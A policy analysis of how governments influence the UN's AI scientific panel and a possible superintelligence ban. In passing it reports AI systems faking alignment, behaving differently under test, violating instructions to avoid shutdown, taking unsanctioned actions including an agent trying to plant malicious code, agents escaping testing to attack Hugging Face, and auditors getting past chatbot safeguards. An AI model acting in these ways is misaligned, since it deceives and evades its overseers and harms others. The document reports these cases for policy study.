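Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute over government influence in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted more influence over nominations and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance. Rich countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Oweke represented one side, but the drafts are consistent with his account.

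Governments changed other terms between June and August. The table compares the United Nations' second revised draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), with the third and fourth drafts and the adopted resolution.

| Issue | 4 June | 24 June | 17 July | Adopted, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations by governments | Due consideration, with other nominations | The same | Not mentioned | Due consideration |
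| Limit on members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| Declaring conflicts of interest | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Hearings in the Assembly | Once a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year |
| Military AI | Only a reference to the non-military scope of the 2024 agreement | The resolution "focuses" on non-military AI | The panel's activities are limited to the non-military domain | The same |

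The organisers had hoped to finish with the July draft. In their letter, Chan Valverde (2025) and her co-facilitator gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object, with silence counting as agreement. The resolution adopted in August nevertheless restored the limit by nationality and the provision for considering governments' nominations. The drafts do not show which governments asked for these changes.

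The change that most clearly affected the panel's content was the exclusion of military AI. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that the June draft made this exclusion explicit and the July draft extended it to the panel's own activities. The panel now leaves out military uses of AI and autonomous weapons. It also leaves out malicious uses of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain, but still covers misuse by people outside governments. Governments therefore removed part of the subject before appointing any experts, much as they dropped the planned IPCC volume on removing carbon from seawater.

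The panel's yearly report must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", wording close to the IPCC's. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) covers a draft that included this requirement. Governments do not approve the report's text, so they cannot use the requirement to remove a sentence, but they can cite it to dismiss the report.

According to its records, the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The United States could have asked for one. On the same day it demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that vote and summarises the speeches on AI. The European Union stressed the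 panel's scientific independence. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group's flexibility did not mean it had given up its demands for help with building capacity and a real part in decisions on AI.

### Forty members and one vote

Governments could nominate candidates but did not choose among them. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, ran an open call and put forward 40 of more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). The Assembly then voted on the list as a whole.

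The UN General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on the impact of AI by 117 votes to 2 on 12 February 2026, in a vote requested by the United States. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The other 72 members recorded no vote.

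The American delegate rejected the UN's AI panel before it had made any findings, calling it "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She also objected to the UN trying to regulate or stifle technologies that would "determine economic and strategic competition".

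Under the IPCC's usual practice of consensus, an objection like this could have held up the whole list. Here, a majority vote overrode it. The panel includes two Americans, the most the rules allow from one country, and only China and Germany have as many. But the panel starts without the support of the United States, which by its own figures has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

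Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia. Ukraine's delegate said the expert had close links with Russian institutions and a management role at a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly was voting on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject only one, and it abstained. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The United Kingdom urged the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

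Governments can also influence the panel through money. The resolution gives it no budget of its own. The UN supplies staff from existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which the UN has to disclose. The donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with origins in technology wealth. The panel acknowledges that it could not have done its work without them. If one of these governments withdrew, the panel would have few other donors, whereas the IPCC has kept working without American money.

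### What the panel says about losing control of AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, after three months of work, a three-day meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The panel's co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel concludes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. It writes that as people give more freedom to AI agents, systems that can plan and act with little supervision, the risk of losing control of them "grows significantly", and that existing oversight cannot manage this risk adequately. A model may pretend to share its developers' aims, secretly pursue other goals, or recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being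 shut down.

Developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect the resulting feedback loop to speed up progress. The panel thinks this makes loss of control more likely, because people would find it harder to control systems that "might eventually outsmart humans". It lists superintelligence among the terms people have used for AI, but makes no finding on whether anyone could make it safe.

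The panel cites little evidence for some of these statements. Its main paragraph on loss of control has no references. In a later section, the panel says that control methods remain underdeveloped and cites only *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, which cannot show how far the methods had developed by 2026. The statement may well be right, and other passages cite newer work on deception and on models that recognise tests. But a government that wanted to cast doubt on the finding could easily start by pointing to these gaps in the evidence.

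The panel was due to present the report at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July (United Nations, 2026). Governments could comment there but had no text to approve. The Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, write a summary of the discussion, and the panel has said it will take the outcomes into account. The panel also "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", so governments may be able to influence what it studies next.

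Guterres went further than the panel is allowed to. His message to governments at the launch was "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. The panel's own text sometimes comes close to advice too, as when it says that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems.

### How the panel records disagreement

The report has a general disclaimer that its content represents "a broad consensus" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. It does not include individual dissents, so readers cannot tell which points members doubted or how many did.

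The panel shows clearly where researchers disagree about economics. It gives ten-year forecasts of AI's effect on productivity, the lowest of which is below 1%, alongside a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also contrasts the employment losses of young American workers in jobs exposed to AI with Danish data that show almost no effect.

The panel's report does not present a range of views on loss of control. Its passages on the subject also lack the IPCC's ratings of confidence and likelihood, so a reader cannot tell whether the panel considers loss of control probable or only possible. The panel lists productivity, jobs and several other subjects as examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, but loss of control is not among them. The report shows no sign of disagreement among members about it. Governments have less to argue about when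 a finding has no rating, but they can also interpret it more freely.

### Has the panel shown that it is independent?

A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel asks for trust without showing how it works. They accept the members' integrity and say that they have no evidence of capture. But the panel has not published how much donors gave, any conditions attached, or its members' declarations of interest. It has also not explained how it chose its topics or what it does when members disagree, which the United Kingdom had asked it to do in February. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

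Governments have no formal means of changing the panel's reports, though the rules cannot rule out private pressure. The resolution gives governments no power to approve the report, and the panel states that it had full discretion over the content. Members serve in a personal capacity and, as UN experts, have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. They must declare conflicts of interest when they are nominated and afterwards.

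The membership is a further safeguard against control by one state. The 40 members come from 37 countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, so a government that influenced its own national would still need the others to accept a change. However, the members come from companies, civil society, governments and international organisations as well as universities, according to the United Nations Information Center's *Leila Minkara*. Oweke counts four whose main job is at a large American technology company, and doubts that the panel can stay independent of such companies.

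The panel keeps its members' declarations of interest confidential, which is less unusual than the criticism suggests. The IPCC does the same, as Tucker and colleagues point out, but a standing committee reviews its members' declarations. They want the panel to have such a committee, with rules on when a member must stand aside, and to publish the declarations.

They also object that the panel gives more prominence to advanced AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms AI already causes, and that this reflects the research interests of some well-known members. This criticism fits the launch better than the report. Both co-chairs spoke about catastrophic danger at the launch, and three of the six warnings that UN News picked out concern control over agents. The report itself devotes a few paragraphs to loss of control and much more space to children's safety, neglected languages, jobs and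 disinformation.

The two AI assessments are also less independent than they look. Bengio leads both, and the panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for several important points, including its warning that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. When the two reports agree on such a point, they are partly repeating the same judgement. A government that distrusted Bengio's views could use this overlap to dismiss both.

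Tucker and colleagues also want a firmer separation between the panel and the UN office that runs its secretariat. Oweke says that governments did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to have this role, because UN bodies compete for mandates and money. The resolution instead refers to staff from across the UN system, but the office coordinates the secretariat. Nine officials from UN bodies served as rapporteurs. The three people who helped with editing and drafting answered to the panel on content. In its report, the panel calls a UN-based platform for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists "one promising option" and says that a fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help. Experts without ties to the UN might have reached the same view, but in these passages the panel's advice coincides with the UN's interests.

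### Has any government changed a finding?

No government is publicly known to have changed a finding in either AI assessment, but governments did change the UN panel's mandate, most importantly by excluding military AI.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Measurements of governments' effect on IPCC summaries relied on public drafts and comments, while Tucker and colleagues are still asking the UN panel for meeting summaries and its responses to outside experts. Both bodies are also young. Governments had been approving IPCC summaries for years before the disputes in Madrid, and so far the UN panel has published only a preliminary report.

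The panel plans its first full report for 2027. During a review in the session that opens that September, the General Assembly can decide whether the panel's terms continue. A majority that disliked the report could change the terms or let them lapse without disputing any of the evidence. The members' appointments run until February 2029, but those who want the panel to survive have a reason to consider, while writing the report, how governments will react to it.

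## Which states would want superintelligence found safe, unsafe or unsettled

The UN panel's warning about losing control of AI does not oblige any government to act. A campaign that began in October 2025 proposes a ban on superintelligence that would last until scientists agreed that it could be made safe. Such a ban would give the panel's findings much more force.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

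The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only when there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and keep control, and when the public strongly supported the step. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, launched the statement on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Tens of thousands of people have signed it, 5,000 of them through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

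*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the first signatories, who included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. They signed as individuals and did not commit any government. Yoshua Bengio, who leads both international AI assessments, also signed, so a government that disliked their conclusions on superintelligence could object that he had already called for a ban.

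The text names no body to decide whether the conditions have been met. It also calls for scientific consensus, which is possible even with a few dissenters, whereas a single government can block consensus in a plenary. Anyone turning the sentence into a treaty would have to choose between these two kinds of consensus.

The second condition is just as open, since the text does not specify which public has to agree or how to measure agreement. The institute released an American poll in which 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the present unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but people can want regulation and still want their country to win.

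Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, wrote that he would have stayed silent about a call never to build superintelligence. He objected to the condition "until proven safe" in a statement calling for a ban, because he did not see how existing research could continue under it. The blogger thezvi, who signed the statement and reproduces the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe and thinks the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But deciding what level is acceptable is a political judgement. Two governments could accept the same estimate of the risk, say 2%, and still disagree about whether to call superintelligence safe.

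### The rule decides who has the power

No government has yet voted on such a finding, so the discussion of voting rules and motives below is analysis, though the votes and statements it cites are on record. In the table, a "racing state" is one that treats being ahead in advanced AI as a strategic goal.

| Rule | What happens if governments disagree | Who has the power |
|---|---|---|
| A ban stays until all governments agree on "safe" | The ban stays | Any one state that wants the ban |
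| A ban starts only when all governments agree on "unsafe" | Development continues | Any one racing state |
| A majority decides | The larger side wins | Undecided states, and whoever can win them over |
| A chair or an expert panel decides | The chair or panel still gives an answer | Whoever appoints them |

The first two rules both require unanimity and differ only in their starting point, so governments would have good reason to fight over whether a ban begins before the assessment or waits for its result. A state content with the starting point does not need a finding in its favour, because a text that leaves the question unsettled has the same effect.

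Majority voting removes the single veto but cannot make the losers cooperate. The UN's AI panel, for example, started work without American support.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a ban on training any AI model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. That is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a leading model in 2025. Every change would need unanimous agreement from an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, so either government could keep the ban in place. Other countries in the treaty could recommend amendments but would have no vote.

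Scher and colleagues see the double veto as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it would also make the limits harder to tighten. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower a limit at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. On past trends, the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year. The draft restricts research to stop that trend. If research continued anyway, a limit that one government refused to lower would allow stronger systems every year.

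The draft leaves open the conditions for lifting the ban. They might include years of success in alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), an established consensus that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Each added condition would give a government that wanted to keep the ban another reason to refuse to lift it.

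### What unanimity costs

Suppose each government independently accepts a finding with the same probability. The chance that all of them accept it is that probability raised to the power of the number of governments. With five governments at 90% each, it is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. With 195 governments at 99% each, it is 0.99<sup>195</sup>, or 14%. For an even chance that all 195 accept, each would have to be 99.6% likely to do so. If a simple majority were enough, the five governments at 90% would accept the finding 99% of the time.

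Real plenaries reach agreement much more often than this, since the IPCC has approved a long series of summaries. One reason is that governments do not decide independently. If 195 states acted as ten blocs, each 99% likely to accept, the chance of agreement would be about 90%. Many governments also stay away or say nothing, and a delegation that objects alone risks having its country named in a footnote.

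The other reason is that delegates can change the text until the objections stop. These changes can weaken it, as in the invented case of four governments, where a sentence that started at strength 8 ended at 3. A somewhat weaker sentence in a climate summary still tells readers something, but a ban needs a yes or a no on whether superintelligence can be made safe. If delegates softened "can be made safe" to "could be developed with reduced risk under certain conditions", they would then have to argue about whether that sentence lifts the ban.

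### States in the lead

A state that leads in AI and wants to deploy superintelligence needs a finding of "safe" only if a ban is already in force. Without a ban, it is enough that governments never agree on "unsafe". Even under a ban, a finding of "safe" would also free its rivals to deploy, so a state with a small lead would gain less from it.

The United States comes closest to this type. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026, "We must stay ahead," and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*, Epoch Times). Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology and calls it "almost completely good" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

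In these remarks, "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. So Trump was praising a technology that already exists, which shows little about his view of machines that would outperform people at nearly everything. Governments asking whether superintelligence is safe might therefore mean different things by the word.

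The American position is also mixed. Trump has said the technology "may be too super", and he wants "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". In Congress, the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A change of president or congressional majority could change which finding the United States wants.

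A state that leads in AI may prefer to keep others from catching up. It would then want a finding of "unsafe" that covered only systems more powerful than its own, or systems in other countries' hands. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly lets the recognised nuclear powers keep weapons that it forbids to everyone else. A ban on equal terms would not protect the leader's position. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft agreement would give up the American lead in AI.

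The United States is already trying to slow China's AI development without any international finding on safety. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. On his view, the danger depends on who has the technology. An international finding that superintelligence is unsafe in anyone's hands would undermine that argument.

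### States that are behind

A trailing state can gain from a finding of "unsafe" if it stops the leader. If the trailing state mainly wants time to catch up, it would prefer a ban that lasts until it has done so, followed by a finding of "safe". The closer it is to the leader, the less it gains from a halt.

It is hard to tell which finding China would want. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. The two estimates are of different things, and Bessent had reason to present the American lead as large. China might prefer to keep competing if the six-month estimate is the better guide to the race, but a halt would be more attractive if Bessent's is.

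Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China also voted for the UN panel. But a trailing state gives up very little by endorsing human control in general, so it could use these words whether or not it was sincerely worried.

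China's actions suggest that it wants to catch up. It is developing its own chips and, as Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, courting other countries with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. Its ministries publicly opposed the new American chip rules. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that stopping the spiral of export controls was "very important for China". A finding of "unsafe" might make the spiral harder to stop, because Washington could cite it to justify stricter controls.

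A state that planned to break a ban in secret would also want superintelligence found unsafe, and would want weak inspections, so that its rivals stopped while it continued. In a plenary it would look like a state that sincerely feared the technology. No government is known to have such a plan, and Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state AI facilities probably did not exist yet.

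Even a state that would keep to an agreement may change which finding it wants if it suspects others of cheating. Scher and colleagues expect each of the two powers to assume that the other is hiding chips. Their draft agreement would require governments to declare every cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, and would let inspectors visit. Even so, they expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that feared a secret project enough would want a finding of "safe", or no finding, even if it believed the warnings.

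### States outside the race

Most governments have no prospect of building superintelligence but would be harmed by any disaster it caused. They therefore have a stronger reason than the states racing to build it to want an accurate assessment of its safety, much as Singapore wants safe aircraft without building any.

They also want things they could get in exchange for agreeing to a finding. The Group of 77 and China, for example, still wants help building capacity. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure to countries that join their agreement, with economic sanctions where necessary. They believe a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states, but nobody has tested this. A unanimity rule would let each of these states trade its veto for such benefits. Scher and colleagues' draft would give none of them a vote,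 so the United States and China would have less reason to listen to them.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it is not a UN member state and would have no seat in a plenary modelled on the IPCC's. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could follow the agreement without joining, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two governments that matter most, the United States and China, have begun to discuss AI directly. Their officials discussed it during trade consultations in September 2026, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. Trump then hosted Xi in Washington, and their governments agreed on a continuing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports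 that the next exchange was due by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

In a speech before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, let each side warn the other of serious incidents and keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

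The visible results by late November were modest. Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing. Even so, these announcements were a change for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China win.

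None of the announced aims would produce a joint judgement on superintelligence. The exchange of testing methods comes closest, because governments that test models in similar ways would find it harder to dispute the results. Agreement is also easier with only two parties. If each government were 90% likely to accept a finding, both would accept it 81% of the time, while five governments would all accept it 59% of the time. But each of the two would still have a veto, and the other 193 governments would have no say.

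### If losing control would harm everyone

All this assumes that a state could gain from a false finding. The strongest objection to that assumption is that superintelligence differs from oil exports or emission targets, because a system that escaped human control would also harm the country that built it. Tristan Harris, an American technology campaigner who signed the statement, wrote that neither side "wins" by building something much smarter than itself that it cannot control. Scher and colleagues likewise call the race "lose-lose" and the incentives to cheat on a ban "illusory".

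The objection is right about governments that believe the danger is serious and trust each other to stop. An invented example shows how much depends on these two conditions. Suppose that a government gives the following values to four outcomes:

- Nobody builds superintelligence: 0.
- It builds superintelligence first and keeps control: 1.
- Its rival builds superintelligence first and keeps control: −1.
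- Anyone builds superintelligence and loses control: −20.

If the government thinks the chance of losing control is 10%, building first is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20, or −1.1. It would rather have a ban that everyone obeys, and a false finding of "safe" would harm it.

If a state thinks the chance of catastrophe is below about 5%, building superintelligence first is worth more than 0 to it, so it prefers to go ahead. It would not consider a finding of "safe" false.

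Now suppose the state accepts the 10% risk but expects its rival to build superintelligence whatever the finding. Letting the rival go first is worth −0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −2.9, which is worse than the −1.1 from going first itself, so the state would want the ban lifted even though it believes the warnings. It would do better to let the rival go first only if its own haste raised the risk to at least about 19%.

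A value of −20 is very mild for a disaster that might kill everyone. At −1,000, a government that trusted the ban would go ahead only if it thought the risk was below about 0.1%. A government that expected its rival to build anyway would still race if doing so raised the risk by less than about 0.2 percentage points. A heavier loss therefore strengthens the objection, but mostly for governments that believe the ban will hold.

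Some evidence suggests that people in power doubt or discount the danger. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. Experts disagree about the risk too. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks, so most gave a lower figure. A president with two years left in office may also give more weight to gains that arrive before he leaves than to a disaster that might come later.

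Some heads of AI companies believe the warnings and continue anyway. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic builds advanced AI, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. These executives do not decide for governments, but a government that expects its rival to go ahead reasons the same way as Musk.

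Better evidence could persuade governments that doubt the danger, but it would do much less for governments that distrust each other, which need a way to check that their rivals have stopped. Harris is more hopeful because, he says, Xi personally asked for an understanding with Joe Biden that would keep AI out of nuclear command and control. That understanding and the one on military decisions announced after Shenzhen show that the two rivals can agree on limits. But both concern uses of AI that neither government appears to want, and neither requires the country that is ahead to give up its lead.

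## How racing states could bend the finding, and where the climate comparison fails

No international body has yet made a finding on superintelligence, so any account of how a racing state might bend one is conjecture. But such an account can draw on what governments have done to other assessments and on how companies and governments test AI in 2026.

### Scope and experts

The finding would depend heavily on how governments put the question. A state that wanted a finding of "safe" could ask for an assessment of only the systems developers have already tested. Experts could then accurately report good test results, although none of the tested systems would be a superintelligence. A state that wanted to stop a rival could ask only about models that anyone can download, which would single out the Chinese companies that release theirs this way. A state that wanted no finding could insist on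 proof that superintelligence would be safe in all circumstances, which no test can give.

Governments have already excluded military AI from the UN panel's work, so a racing state could place a superintelligence project under its armed forces and argue that the panel had no mandate to examine it. The other AI assessment does not depend on the UN's terms, so it is harder to keep a subject out of both. Its latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel.

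States could also bend the finding through the choice of experts. Few people have worked on the most advanced systems, and many of those who have are employees of the companies that build them. A state could demand strict conflict-of-interest rules but press them against only one side, and the demand would sound like good practice whichever side it targeted. Excluding company employees would remove many people with a financial reason to call the technology safe. Excluding everyone who signed the Statement on Superintelligence would remove many of the technology's critics, including Yoshua Bengio.

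A state that wanted no finding could instead nominate people with extreme views in both directions. Maria Ressa, the UN panel's co-chair, told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus to include a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This requirement protects the panel from overstating the evidence, but it might also let a few determined dissenters keep a subject out. The limit on members per country and the single vote on the whole list make it difficult for one government to get such a group onto the panel.

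### Who holds the evidence

Controlling the evidence is probably the most effective way to bend a finding, because experts cannot weigh results they have not seen. Most of the evidence on advanced AI comes from two countries. US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions in the rest of the world 13, according to UN panel figures quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. The panel also calls the institutions needed for independent risk assessment "embryonic". The companies that build the technology still run many of the safety assessments, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026).

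The American government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Few outsiders are likely to have seen as much of these models as its testers. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that companies had not released. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, and it could test in classified settings, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent institute, NIST.

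The public has seen very little of the centre's work since June. On 2 June President Trump ordered a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. In November the centre, by then renamed, was still not publishing and had no permanent head. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House wanted the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that this could lead to altered or muted findings,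 though nobody has shown that the centre changed a result. Others think that being closer to the president could bring more money to the centre, whose budget of 10 million dollars a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Some of the secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers would help attackers. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the tests give the government an early look at cyber capabilities that it would want to keep private anyway. That does not explain why the rules themselves are secret. Under a voluntary framework finalised by early August, companies can submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Neither they nor the government have to publish the results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing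 AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the unclassified terms. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration reached an agreement with the group in September but then declined to produce key documents.

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes more. In late July it ran 122 tests of AI agents and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, 17 by agents using Anthropic's model Mythos 5. One agent tried and failed to insert malicious code into a real software project, inventing online identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off the companies' cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do, so the results do not describe ordinary use. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security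 Incidents* (2026) describes these tests and adds that companies give the institute access voluntarily and that ministers have not ruled out a law.

That access can end without any dispute over the science. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not given the institute its next model, Mythos 5.1, for testing before release, although similar American organisations had it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Governments can cut access too. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred non-Americans, including foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries, from two Anthropic models. It lifted the ban less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Washington imposed the ban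 for security reasons, but a racing state could use a similar rule to keep foreign testers away from its models shortly before an assessment.

### How selected evidence could mislead

A state could push experts towards a finding of "safe" without falsifying any results. The British institute warned in July that tests run with little computing power can underestimate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A government that supplied only results from such tests would make its systems look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than they are.

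A state could also do the reverse and present results obtained with the safeguards switched off as ordinary behaviour, or it could publish tests only of its rival's models. Before the American centre stopped publishing, its reports included two evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Senator Ted Budd asked for publication to resume, partly because such reports help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If the centre resumed publishing but covered only Chinese models, its reports could all be accurate, and an international panel that relied on them would still have a lopsided record.

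A state that wanted no finding could refuse to share its evidence, as China did with the raw data on early COVID-19 patients. Withholding evidence would help the state only if it preferred what would happen without a finding, so a leading state would gain nothing by doing so while a ban was in force.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone with enough computing power can run a downloadable model. With other models, outsiders can test only the products that companies sell. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, covertly tested four popular chatbots. Its investigators got past the safeguards of all four and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the auditors withheld their prompts for safety reasons and did not disclose which chatbot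 gave which answer. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that they also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare the products. So a government can test public products without permission, but other governments cannot easily repeat the test, and nobody can examine unreleased models this way.

Public incident records are also weak evidence. In July, agents that the American company OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has an entry on the attack titled *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). An AI system wrote the summary, which mentions models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic together and reads as if all of them had attacked Hugging Face.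 The entry carries a warning not to treat it as the OECD's official view.

A state that tried to hide a serious failure would face some obstacles. If an agent broke into another organisation's computers, the victim could speak out. Some insiders are also willing to go public. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of the most advanced development. The statement expressed their opinion but disclosed no test results.

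### Wording, timing and reception

Neither AI assessment has a plenary that could soften its wording, so a government would have to work through individual members or get the General Assembly to add an approval step when it reviews the UN panel in 2027. The panel's first short brief, on the Hugging Face attack, shows how much a small edit could change. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI agents will stay controllable. Removing the second point would make the passage sound reassuring, while removing the first could make it read as a forecast of disaster. A state that wanted no finding could keep both and remove the panel's main point, which is that stopping this attack is no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents.

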